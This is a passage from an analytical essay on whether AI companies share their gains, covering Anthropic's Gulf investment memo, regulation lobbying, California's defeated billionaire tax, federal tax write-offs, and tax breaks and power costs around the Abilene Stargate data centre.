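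Amodei argued in his defence that Anthropic needed the money to compete. He estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Musk, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined Trump in Saudi Arabia in May 2025, while Anthropic's leaders stayed away. Qatar's state investment fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September.

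Amodei was unusually frank in the memo, calling the decision "a real downside" and saying he was "not thrilled about it". But admitting the compromise doesn't make it smaller, and the rulers who invest get the same return either way. Mowshowitz reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which makes its need for Gulf money look less desperate than Amodei suggested. However, Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and in 2025 it could not have known how easily it would raise money elsewhere.

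Anthropic replied publicly that "we believe fundamentally in sharing the benefits of AI" and that it already served the Middle East commercially. Ordinary people in the region may well benefit from being sold Claude, but selling shares to a state investment fund mainly benefits whoever controls the fund.

The memo shows Anthropic giving up a principle when following it might have put the company behind its rivals. It is not direct evidence about dividends or taxes, but a tax that only Anthropic paid would create the same pressure. This is a reason to give more weight to Anthropic's support for rules that bind everyone than to its promises about what it will do alone.

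### The charge of self-serving regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. This would be a form of *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

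The charge is right only if the laws Anthropic backed cover the competitors it is said to want to hold back, and cost them proportionately more than they cost Anthropic. The laws' size thresholds make this unlikely for start-ups. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and train models with an enormous amount of computing power. It also supported New York's RAISE Act, whose final version has the same revenue threshold.

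Anthropic was more cautious about SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill. It asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not formally endorse it. Anthropic would have had little reason to ask for a weaker bill if it wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork.

The competitors these laws do cover include OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford to write a safety report. Anthropic does gain from the laws, because it was already publishing safety policies and others must now do the same. But a company that sincerely wanted to spend money on safety would also ask for such laws, so that careless rivals couldn't undercut it.

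The charge deserves more attention when applied to Anthropic's newer proposals. In addition to transparency, its June 2026 framework for advanced AI calls for independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases. If a company needs months of outside testing before a launch, the delay could hurt a newcomer with one product much more than Anthropic. Whether such rules protect the public or the leading companies would depend on where lawmakers set the thresholds and how quickly the evaluators worked.

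Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in its support for limits on chip exports to China. Amodei compares selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chinese companies also make some of Claude's cheapest competitors, so the limits would help Anthropic even if Amodei had no security concerns. However, Anthropic has also cut off Chinese-controlled customers, which Amodei said in February 2026 had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

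Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic far more, though that dispute was not about sharing wealth. Taxes on tokens, AI companies or capital gains would also cost the company or its owners money, but only if Congress passed them.

### Candour and publicity

Warnings about AI can work as advertising. A company that warns the public its product may soon do half of all entry-level office work is also telling employers and investors how valuable that product could be. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

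Speaking out did Anthropic some political harm. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amodei's forecast of job losses had annoyed the Trump administration. But Amodei's own evidence suggests that the harm was small at first. In the January essay, a month before the ban on Anthropic's products, he wrote that people had told the company to stop criticising government policy, but that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year. He meant this to encourage other companies, and it also means that the criticism was not yet a *costly signal*, an act too damaging for an insincere company to imitate.

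The timing of the Public Benefit Fund also fits a publicity motive. Anthropic announced it eight days before making its registration document public, and amid growing public hostility to AI, as Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. The founders' pledge is harder to explain this way, because Amodei had written about it nine months earlier.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has been less candid with investors than with everyone else. He argues that the registration document mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. His complaint is about safety rather than jobs, and companies' lawyers tend to prefer dry language. But Anthropic is proud of its frankness, and it had good reason to be frank with investors because they had the most money at stake in November.

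Even a self-interested warning can be useful. Amodei's forecast has a number and a date, so the public can check it by 2030 and governments can prepare for it. That makes it more valuable than a vague promise of growth. But it narrows the gap between promise and conduct only if money or binding rules follow, and most of the money has yet to move. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to hold most of theirs until November 2027.

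## Taxes on AI wealth

An executive can call for higher taxes on AI wealth without expecting to pay any, so their response to a specific proposal with a rate and a due date is a better test of their support. In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had given about $102 million to the campaign against it. In 2025, Congress expanded write-offs that helped several of the largest AI companies cut their tax bills by billions of dollars, though they will have to pay some of that money later.

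### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have taxed anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026 and was worth at least $1 billion at the end of that year. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains that the 5% rate applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion. The rate rose gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. The tax excluded directly held real estate and most retirement accounts.

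SEIU-UHW, a healthcare workers' union, proposed the tax to make up for federal cuts to health programmes. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to healthcare, and most of the rest to education and food assistance. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, at least twice the value of the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the US government.

The tax covered every kind of billionaire, and none of the money was reserved for people who lose work to AI. But many of the state's billionaires made their money as technology company executives or investors, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's official budget analysis, *Proposition 40* (2026). Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) called the fight a test of whether AI creates shared prosperity.

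### How a founder would have paid

A founder can be a billionaire on paper and have little cash. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a private AI company that investors last valued at $40 billion, along with $40 million of publicly traded shares and a $20 million house. The house would be exempt. Under the rules in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the company could not be valued below the price in any funding round within two years of the valuation date, unless the founder had clear evidence that the price was far too high. The founder's taxable wealth would be $4.04 billion and the tax would be $202 million, about five times the value of the shares they can easily sell.

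The founder could pay the full tax in 2027 or in five yearly instalments. Paying in instalments would cost about $30 million more, because of a 7.5% annual charge on the unpaid balance.

The founder could also open a deferral account, because their tax exceeds the value of their publicly traded assets. They would owe about $40 million at first and could postpone the other $162 million. Whenever they later took money out of the deferred shares, the state would collect 5% of the amount withdrawn. If the company failed, the founder would owe nothing more on those shares, but if it became ten times as valuable, the state would collect ten times as much.

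This mostly answers the objection that founders would have to sell their companies to pay tax on paper gains. It works less well for founders whose companies have just gone public. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and its seven founders held stakes worth an average of about $20 billion each at the listing price. Any of them who lived in California would have owed roughly $1 billion on a stake of that size, and probably could not have used the deferral account, because the shares now trade on an exchange. Yet the founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027. Paying in instalments would have cut the first payment to about $200 million. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares would not have reduced the bill, because only legally enforceable pledges made by October 15, 2025 counted.

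The rule on voting rights was harder to defend. If the founder in the example had half the votes in the private company, the state would have presumed they owned half of it, and the tax on that stake would have been $1 billion instead of $200 million. The founder could have corrected this with a certified appraisal and "clear and convincing evidence", but it is odd to start from a figure that may be five times too high.

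### Who fought the tax, and who accepted it

California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. State lawmakers can't override the ban, so only another ballot measure could undo it (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

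*Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reports that opponents spent $378.4 million and supporters $33.5 million. The opponents' figure includes money for two countermeasures, Propositions 41 and 42. The comparison is fair because the union had to fight all three campaigns with the same money.

Almost all of the opposition money passed through Building a Better California, a committee that Brin set up in January. The state's campaign finance regulator lists $158.5 million from the committee against Proposition 40, $59 million for Proposition 41 and $159.2 million for Proposition 42 (FPPC, 2026). Besides Brin, its main donors included John Doerr, a Google director, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and the venture capitalist Michael Moritz also joined the effort. Fortune (2026) reported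 that the group helped push up the price of collecting signatures, so the union had to spend more to get the tax on the ballot.

These were mostly personal gifts, so Brin's spending should not count as Google's. No major AI company appears in the regulator's lists of top donors for or against the three measures, although OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to a campaign for affordable housing bonds. The lists leave out smaller donors and most of the people behind Building a Better California, so a company gift is still possible.

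Brin may not have owed the tax. He established residency in Nevada near the end of 2025, according to the Times of San Diego, but Fortune (2026) reported his donations alongside a possible bill of $13 billion. Both can be right, since California could have disputed when he left. If he did face that bill, lowering the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point would have saved him an expected $130 million, more than the $102 million he gave. Brin's explanation was that his family had fled socialism in the Soviet Union and "I don't want California to end up in the same place".

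*‘Don’t leave’* (Munis, 2026) reported that the proposal had also led Google's other founder, Larry Page, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to leave the state. The investor Peter Thiel left before the deadline and gave $3 million to a separate committee against the tax.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the opposite view. "I'm perfectly fine with it", he said of the billionaires tax on January 6, in an interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says He’s ‘Perfectly Fine’ With Billionaires Tax* (2026). He was then the ninth-richest person in the world, so the tax would have cost him billions. Huang didn't campaign for it, but he had stayed in California past the date that made him liable, which is stronger evidence of his view than the interview.

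Neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei appears among the top donors on either side. In his January essay, Amodei objected to badly designed taxes, which could include California's proposal, but he didn't single out wealth taxes. The union supplied about 98% of the money the regulator lists in favour of the tax. The largest individual donor on that side gave only $201,000.

### Would the tax have driven wealth away?

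California depends heavily on income tax from rich people, and Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a state wealth tax would drive them and their businesses out. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars once and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. If the tax raised $50 billion, the yearly losses would take more than 50 years to add up to that amount, ignoring interest. An earlier estimate from the office set no upper limit on the losses, putting them at hundreds of millions of dollars "or more" a year. Neither estimate makes the departure of rich residents a decisive objection to the tax, though both leave out the jobs that might move with a billionaire's company.

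The union's $100 billion estimate looks too high because some billionaires left the state. It is 5% of the $2 trillion that California's billionaires owned, so it is right only if none of them left in time or found a way to pay less. Proposition 40 used a past residency date to stop people from escaping the tax by moving after the campaign began, but the California Budget Center thought a court challenge was likely and its outcome uncertain.

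A tax on wealth that people already have, with a residency date in the past, gives investors little reason to change their plans. They might if they expected a second tax, and a state that has collected $50 billion this way would be tempted to do it again. This risk is a good argument for a binding limit on repeat taxes. The claim that the tax could spread to ordinary Californians is much weaker. Ma (2026), in *‘Trojan horse’*, reported that legislators could amend the measure by a two-thirds vote, but that courts would also have a say. Any amendment had to further the measure's purposes, and the measure authorised only a one-time tax on billionaires.

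Opposing Proposition 40 doesn't show that someone is against sharing wealth, since some opponents had no fortune at stake. The state's teachers' and doctors' associations opposed the tax, and Newsom's office called it fundamentally flawed even after the union offered in June to cut the rate to 2%.

Paying for Proposition 42 is stronger evidence, because the measure bans well-designed state wealth taxes along with bad ones. Hwang reports that it was also meant to block Proposition 40, so some of the spending was tactical. But the donors could have backed a narrower measure, such as a ban on taxes based on where people lived on a past date.

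In the same election, Californians voted to keep a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and no committee opposing it raised as much as $1 million. Billionaires did little to fight this tax, which does not reach most of their wealth because a founder who holds unsold shares can have a small taxable income.

### The federal write-offs

Companies pay a 21% federal tax on what they earn after deducting their costs. When a company buys equipment that lasts for years, the basic principle is to spread the deduction over those years. The 2025 tax law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost at once.

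Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year before the cost of equipment, and buys $5 billion of servers that last five years.

| | Cost spread over five years | Cost written off at once |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in year 1 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Tax in year 1 | $1.89 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Tax in each of years 2 to 5 | $1.89 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Total tax over five years | $9.45 billion | $9.45 billion |

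The company pays the same total tax but keeps $840 million for longer, like an interest-free loan from the government. If it buys $5 billion of servers every year, the loan grows to $2.1 billion and stays there. If its purchases keep rising, as they have at the companies building AI data centres, the loan keeps growing too.

The law treats research in a similar way. Starting in 2022, companies had to spread deductions for their US research costs over five years. The 2025 law restored immediate deductions and let companies deduct the remaining costs from earlier years.

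#### The $51 billion estimate

In *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, Gardner (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together paid about $15 billion in federal income tax for 2025, or 4.9% of their $315 billion in reported US profits. At the full 21% rate, they would have paid about $66 billion. "Avoid" here means legally paying less than that. Gardner works at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank.

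Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, broke the savings down.

| Tax break | Saving in 2025 | Will the companies pay later? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster write-offs for equipment | $15.3 billion | Yes, but new purchases can keep postponing it |
| Catch-up deductions for past research | $13.8 billion | Yes, through smaller deductions in later years |
| Deductions for staff stock options | $9.7 billion | No |
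| Research tax credit | $8.8 billion | No |
| Lower rate on some foreign sales | More than $4.5 billion | No |

The items add up to slightly more than the $51 billion total because other rules raised the companies' tax bills. About $29 billion is tax deferred to later years. The remaining $23 billion or so is a permanent saving, but much of it comes from rules older than the 2025 law, so that law permanently saved the companies much less than $51 billion.

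Later results raised the total. In August, ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) put Microsoft first with $18.7 billion and Nvidia at $6.8 billion. Excluding the bank JPMorgan Chase, the companies on the list are all large AI companies, and those five saved $75 billion.

A separate 15% minimum tax on large companies' reported profits is supposed to limit such savings, but it exempts fast write-offs for equipment. Meta expected the minimum tax to cancel about $16 billion of its savings from the 2025 law. Wamhoff and Gardner report that the Treasury has since proposed a rule that might restore most of that amount.

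#### Did the companies ask for this?

Technology trade groups, including the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, lobbied for the research deduction, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Trump Handouts to Big Tech* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to technology chief executives that "corporations like yours" also wanted the deduction to apply to past spending. Both are critics, and neither statement shows which companies asked their trade groups to act. Companies far outside the technology industry also urged Congress to act, including a brewery and a sausage maker, according to Wamhoff and Gardner. The evidence that AI companies sought the equipment write-off is weaker, though they clearly welcomed the law. Meta's finance chief told investors to expect "significant cash tax savings", Quartz reported.

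The best defence of immediate write-offs is that equipment is a real cost. A company can already deduct wages in the year it pays them, and making it wait years to deduct the full cost of a server discourages investment. If data centres bring the growth that AI companies promise, a tax rule that speeds up their construction is consistent with that promise.

But the rule probably had little effect on how much the largest AI companies built. Quartz reports that faster write-offs cut Meta's federal tax by $5 billion, while Meta planned $135 billion of capital spending for 2026. Meta was also competing with rivals that were spending similar sums. The catch-up deduction can't be defended as an incentive, because it applies to research that companies have already done. The government also gets less money in the years when, by the companies' own forecasts, workers may most need help.

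### What opponents offered instead

Newsom proposed a national minimum tax that would make billionaires pay at least the same rate as their workers. Building a Better California supported housing measures and gave at least $7 million to two of them, compared with about $377 million for its campaigns on the wealth tax and its countermeasures. Cheaper housing would help many people, but it wouldn't give them a share of AI's gains.

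OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and Amodei has suggested similar ideas. These are closer to real alternatives, but neither proposal includes a rate. A capital gains tax also applies only when someone sells, so a founder who kept their shares for life would pay nothing on the gains. Higher corporate taxes would raise less than expected from AI companies if Congress left the write-offs in place. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill avoids both problems by taking shares directly, but at 50% it would take far more than any of the companies has offered.

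A national tax would address the concern about billionaires leaving California much better than a state tax, because they couldn't avoid it by moving to Nevada. Proposition 42 doesn't block a national tax. Donors who opposed California's tax only because billionaires could leave the state should therefore be willing to support Newsom's national version, although Brin's stated objection was to socialism.

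## Data centres and the promise of local benefit

Towns that host data centres usually gain tax revenue and temporary construction work, but few permanent jobs. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, local tax discounts could cost more than $4 million for each of the 400 permanent jobs that the city's development agency promised. Data centres can also push other customers' electricity bills up or down, depending largely on who pays for new power lines and plants. In 2026 AI companies pledged to cover those costs, though several of them had opposed a binding version of that commitment in Ohio.

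### The Stargate campus in Abilene

The first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, is in Abilene, a city of about 126,000 people. Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land. Crusoe builds the data centres, and Oracle leases them to supply OpenAI with computing power.

In 2021 Lancium expected to invest $2.4 billion in its Abilene campus over 20 years and create 57 jobs, according to Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021). By May 2025 the promised investment had grown to $47 billion, in eight buildings, according to *Project Radiance* (2025), an announcement by the city's development agency, the Development Corporation of Abilene. The table compares the promises with later records. Most of the recent figures come from *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, a report by Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026) for the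 Austin radio station KUT.

| | Promise or agreement | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $47 billion | Property worth $419 million at the start of 2025, with the first buildings 41% complete |
| Construction work | Nearly 5,000 workers on site | 9,000 construction jobs, according to Oracle |
| Permanent jobs | 400 | 1,000 expected after completion, according to Oracle |
| City tax income | $22.6 million a year | $30 million a year expected, according to Oracle |
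| Completion | August 2026 | 2027 |

The property value comes from the Central Appraisal District of Taylor County's *State of the Appraisal*, and the forecast of 5,000 workers from the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the city's agreements with the developers included the August 2026 deadline. Missing it isn't necessarily a breach, because the city and county amended their agreements in 2025 and the campus is still growing. A state filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), lists a ninth building that will cost $6.3 billion and open in April 2027.

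OpenAI said Stargate would invest $500 billion and promised it would create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. If every site created permanent jobs at Abilene's rate of 400 for $47 billion, the whole venture would create about 4,300. Oracle's newer figure would raise that to about 10,600.

Counting construction work brings the total much closer to the promise. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) forecast 31,050 job-years (one person working for one year) in the Abilene area, including work at businesses that supply the builders or serve their workers. At that rate, $500 billion would produce about 330,000 job-years, plus any work at equipment factories elsewhere. OpenAI's promise is therefore plausible if a year of temporary work counts as a job, but not if "jobs" means lasting ones.

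### The subsidy per permanent job

Abilene gave the campus an 85% *abatement* (a discount on property tax) for two decades, according to Advisor Perspectives. The Perryman Group's figures imply that Taylor County gave 80%. The school district's taxes are not discounted.

The Perryman Group, an economics firm that used project details from the development agency, expected the finished campus to pay the city $18.6 million a year directly. If that is 15% of the normal tax, the full bill would be $124 million a year and the city would give up about $106 million of it. The county would collect $18 million, or 20% of its normal tax, and give up $72 million. Together they would give up about $178 million a year.

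The cost per job depends on which jobs are counted and how long the tax abatement lasts. Compute Law Blog's *Texas property tax and local tax breaks for AI data centers* puts the legal limit for this kind of abatement at 10 years, but the city's documents describe 20, so the table shows both periods.

| Permanent jobs counted | Subsidy per job over 10 years | Subsidy per job over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
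| 400, the development agency's promise | $4.4 million | $8.9 million |
| 1,000, Oracle's expectation | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| 2,354, including jobs at other local businesses | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |

These estimates assume that the campus keeps its value of about $16.4 billion. Servers lose value quickly, which would shrink both the tax and the subsidy unless the companies kept replacing them. But the Perryman Group's valuation is far below the $47 billion investment announced three months later, so the subsidy could be larger. For comparison, all the property in Abilene had a market value of $16.2 billion in 2025, according to the Central Appraisal District of Taylor County's *2025 Certified Totals* (2025).

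The calculation also counts the discount as money the city would otherwise have had. If the developers would have gone elsewhere without the discount, Abilene lost nothing by offering it and gained $18.6 million a year. For the city alone, the discount raised expected tax income only if there was at least an 85% chance of losing the project without it. For the city, county and school district combined, the threshold is about 47%, because the schools would collect $163 million a year from the campus. The true threshold is probably between the two, because Texas cuts state aid to school districts as their tax base grows.

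Nobody outside the companies knows how likely they were to build without the tax breaks. Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the left-leaning group Every Texan, argued that taxes are "far from the most important" reason for choosing a site, according to Route Fifty's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026). Critics point to the state's cheap land and electricity. Companies often say the opposite in their contracts. In an agreement with the City of El Paso, a developer made its proposal to build data centres conditional on getting a tax abatement. Such terms are weak evidence that a tax break was needed, because any company seeking one has a reason to call it essential.

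OpenAI's suppliers negotiated the original Abilene tax abatement, and local governments approved it. Lancium began working with the city in 2021, more than three years before OpenAI announced Stargate. OpenAI did not negotiate the abatement, but may benefit from it through cheaper computing.

Abilene's terms are unusual mainly for their size. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centres. Together the agreements guaranteed 465 jobs, and roughly half of them had no job requirements. The lost tax comes to over $2 million for each guaranteed job, though the companies may hire more people than the agreements require.

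Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, told Spotlight PA (2026) that permanent jobs at data centres are often in security, maintenance or administration. Local contractors often employ these workers, which can mean worse conditions than they would have as employees of the technology company.

### Why local officials welcome the projects

Most officials' best argument for data centres is tax revenue rather than jobs. Even with a steep tax discount, a campus worth billions can bring in far more tax than the empty land it replaces. The development agency forecasts revenue for Abilene equal to 32% of the city's property tax budget. John Kuhn, the school superintendent, called the projects "a game-changer" that could lower school taxes and help the district borrow to modernise its buildings. Even *The Cult of Data Centers*, a critical essay in the newsletter Boondoggle,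 concedes that the gain in property tax is usually real.

Some places badly need the tax revenue a data centre could bring. Young County, Texas, taxes only about 30% of the market value of its property because of exemptions and special valuations, according to The Olney Enterprise's *County Weighs Data Center, Solar Project in Light of Shrinking Tax Base*. A single large taxpayer could greatly increase the county's revenue.

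By August 2026, a data centre had already boosted the budget of Denton, a city north of Dallas. McPhate (2026), in *Denton starts planning out $2.22B budget with a boost from data center*, reported that the city was proposing a lower property tax rate and higher pay for its employees. Officials warned that the extra revenue from business equipment might not last.

In Abilene, the benefits have been uneven so far. A brewery worker told Hunt and colleagues that the data centre had brought in many customers, but employees at a theatre, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had seen no increase. Average rent had risen nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month, adding about $10,000 to a tenant's annual rent. Oracle expects $30 million in annual income for the city, or about $240 per resident. On these figures, a homeowner may benefit overall, but a tenant facing the average increase is much worse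 off.

The data centre is probably only one cause of the higher rents. Abilene has three universities and an air force base, and it was short of housing before construction started. But thousands of workers arrived at once, and one tenant said a landlord had refused to renew a lease in order to rent the home out for $7,000 a month. Rents may fall when the builders leave, but that won't help families who have already been evicted.

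### State sales-tax exemptions

On top of local abatements, Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25% sales tax on servers, cooling systems, office equipment and electricity. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that the owner of a centre larger than 100,000 square feet must promise to invest $200 million over five years and create 20 well-paid jobs. Owners of the largest centres must promise $500 million and 40 jobs, and can keep the exemption for up to 20 years.

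The number of jobs required stays the same however much a company spends. A company that bought $10 billion of servers would save $625 million, or more than $15 million for each of the 40 jobs it had to create. The Abilene calculation leaves out this exemption. Every $10 billion of exempt purchases there would add about $1.6 million to the subsidy for each of 400 jobs.

Texas gave up $5.4 million through its tax exemption for data centres in 2015. By 2026 the yearly cost had reached at least $1.3 billion, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April. In 2023 the state expected to lose about $130 million in 2025, but the estimate later rose to more than $1 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Officials also know little about whether companies that receive the exemption meet its conditions. By July, Texas had audited 20 of its 138 qualifying data centres and found six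 in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs. Those six must repay the tax, but they may not be typical, since companies have five years to meet the conditions and most are still within that period.

Good Jobs First, which has tried to add up the cost nationally, found in April 2025 that ten states were waiving about $3.1 billion a year in data-centre taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). The combined losses of Georgia and Texas now exceed that total. Georgia alone expects to lose $2.5 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, according to a newer Good Jobs First report quoted by AutoInformed.

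Nobody can calculate the full national revenue loss from data centre tax breaks, because 14 states don't disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in its 2023 fiscal year, Fortune (2026) reported, while the number of exempt projects there rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024.

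The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data centre equipment are not subsidies. States usually exempt business equipment from sales tax, since taxing both the equipment and the final product would tax the same value twice. This is a good argument for exempting servers, but it is less persuasive for a special deal that also covers office equipment and depends on promises about jobs, because an ordinary tax rule would apply to every business without such conditions.

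The Data Center Coalition, a trade group that represents major technology companies, told Texas senators that repealing the state's tax exemption for data centres could end its rise as a data-centre market. Senator Phil King, a Republican, replied that residents would have to make up for the revenue lost through the exemption. By March 2026, more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions, according to *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026). Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption.

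### Confidential negotiations

Residents often learn which company is behind a data centre only after the main terms are settled. The company typically asks local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement, then negotiates through a new subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Texas deals were often negotiated in private through such shell companies, according to KRGV's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026). The El Paso agreement, for example, was with a company called Wurldwide.

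Secrecy has a reasonable business purpose early on, because landowners might raise their prices if they knew a rich technology company was buying. It is much harder to justify once a council is voting on a tax discount, because residents can't check a company's record on jobs or water use elsewhere if they don't know its name. Even after granting tax discounts, Virginia doesn't disclose which companies benefit from the nearly $1 billion it waives each year, according to WYDaily's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025).

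### How a data centre changes other people's electricity bills

Much of the cost of electricity is fixed. A utility has to pay for its lines, substations and power plants no matter how much power it sells, and it spreads those costs over its customers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour carries $100 of fixed cost. A data centre then adds 2 million megawatt-hours of demand, and all customers pay the same rate.

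| New equipment for the data centre | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year | $92 | They pay 8% less |
| $200 million a year | $100 | No change |
| $300 million a year | $108 | They pay 8% more |
| $300 million a year, but the data centre closes | $130 | They pay 30% more |

If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for existing equipment. If the utility has to build a lot, other customers can pay for part of the expansion. They are worst off if the utility builds for a data centre that closes early or never opens, because the new equipment still has to be paid for.

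Bills can also rise through the wholesale market. When demand increases, utilities need power from plants that are more expensive to run, and the most expensive plant needed often sets the price for all the power sold. A data centre can therefore raise its neighbours' bills even if it pays the full cost of the power lines it uses.

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and the price for the year beginning in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

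Evidence from other places suggests the opposite. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity demand had generally seen smaller price increases in the preceding years. This fits the first row of the table, but the study covers a period when many grids still had spare capacity, so it is a poor guide to what happens when several enormous campuses need new power plants at once.

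Government policy can add further costs. The federal government has ordered some ageing fossil-fuel plants to stay open. *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), a report for a progressive climate think tank, warns that keeping every such plant open past its planned retirement could cost electricity customers $3 billion.

### The pledges to pay for power

In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, including new infrastructure. It also promised not to seek reductions in local property tax. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover price increases for consumers when the centres' demand raises wholesale electricity prices.

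In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for the grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary, and a household whose bill rises can't use it to claim a refund. Compliance is also hard to check, because a utility bill doesn't show how much of the price is due to one company's data centre.

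State regulators can make such promises binding by approving special rates for very large customers. The companies' record on these rates is mixed. In Ohio, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed a plan by the utility AEP Ohio and supported an alternative with looser terms. The regulator approved AEP Ohio's plan in July 2025. New data centres in the utility's area must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from the last outcome in the table. The data-centre companies objected that the rule singled out their industry.

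In Indiana, by contrast, Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to a settlement with long contracts and minimum payments, which regulators approved in February 2025. The companies evidently accept binding terms they have helped to negotiate. Both cases came before the 2026 pledges, so the Ohio dispute doesn't show that anyone broke a promise. Opposing a similar rule now would be much harder to defend.

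### Public opposition

A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 put opposition at 65%. State politics has changed too, and only 61 of the 262 data-centre bills introduced in state legislatures in 2026 dealt with incentives, according to an analysis reported by Wisconsin Watch (2026). Most of the others concerned energy, the environment or transparency.

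Local opposition helped block or stall 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Yau and colleagues. Some of the stalled projects may still go ahead, and opposition may not have been the only obstacle. But the total is nearly a third of Stargate's planned investment, so companies have a strong commercial reason to offer towns better terms.

Better financial terms may not be enough to overcome local opposition. In the Gallup poll, people who opposed data centres mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Lexi Smith, who lives across the road from the Abilene campus, told Hunt and colleagues that it had brought traffic, damaged roads and worse air and water, and that no amount of money would make it worth it. If companies paid full taxes and covered the cost of their power, that would address the complaint that residents are subsidising rich companies, but it wouldn't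 help people who mainly object to living next to the site.

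## The companies' own studies of growth and jobs

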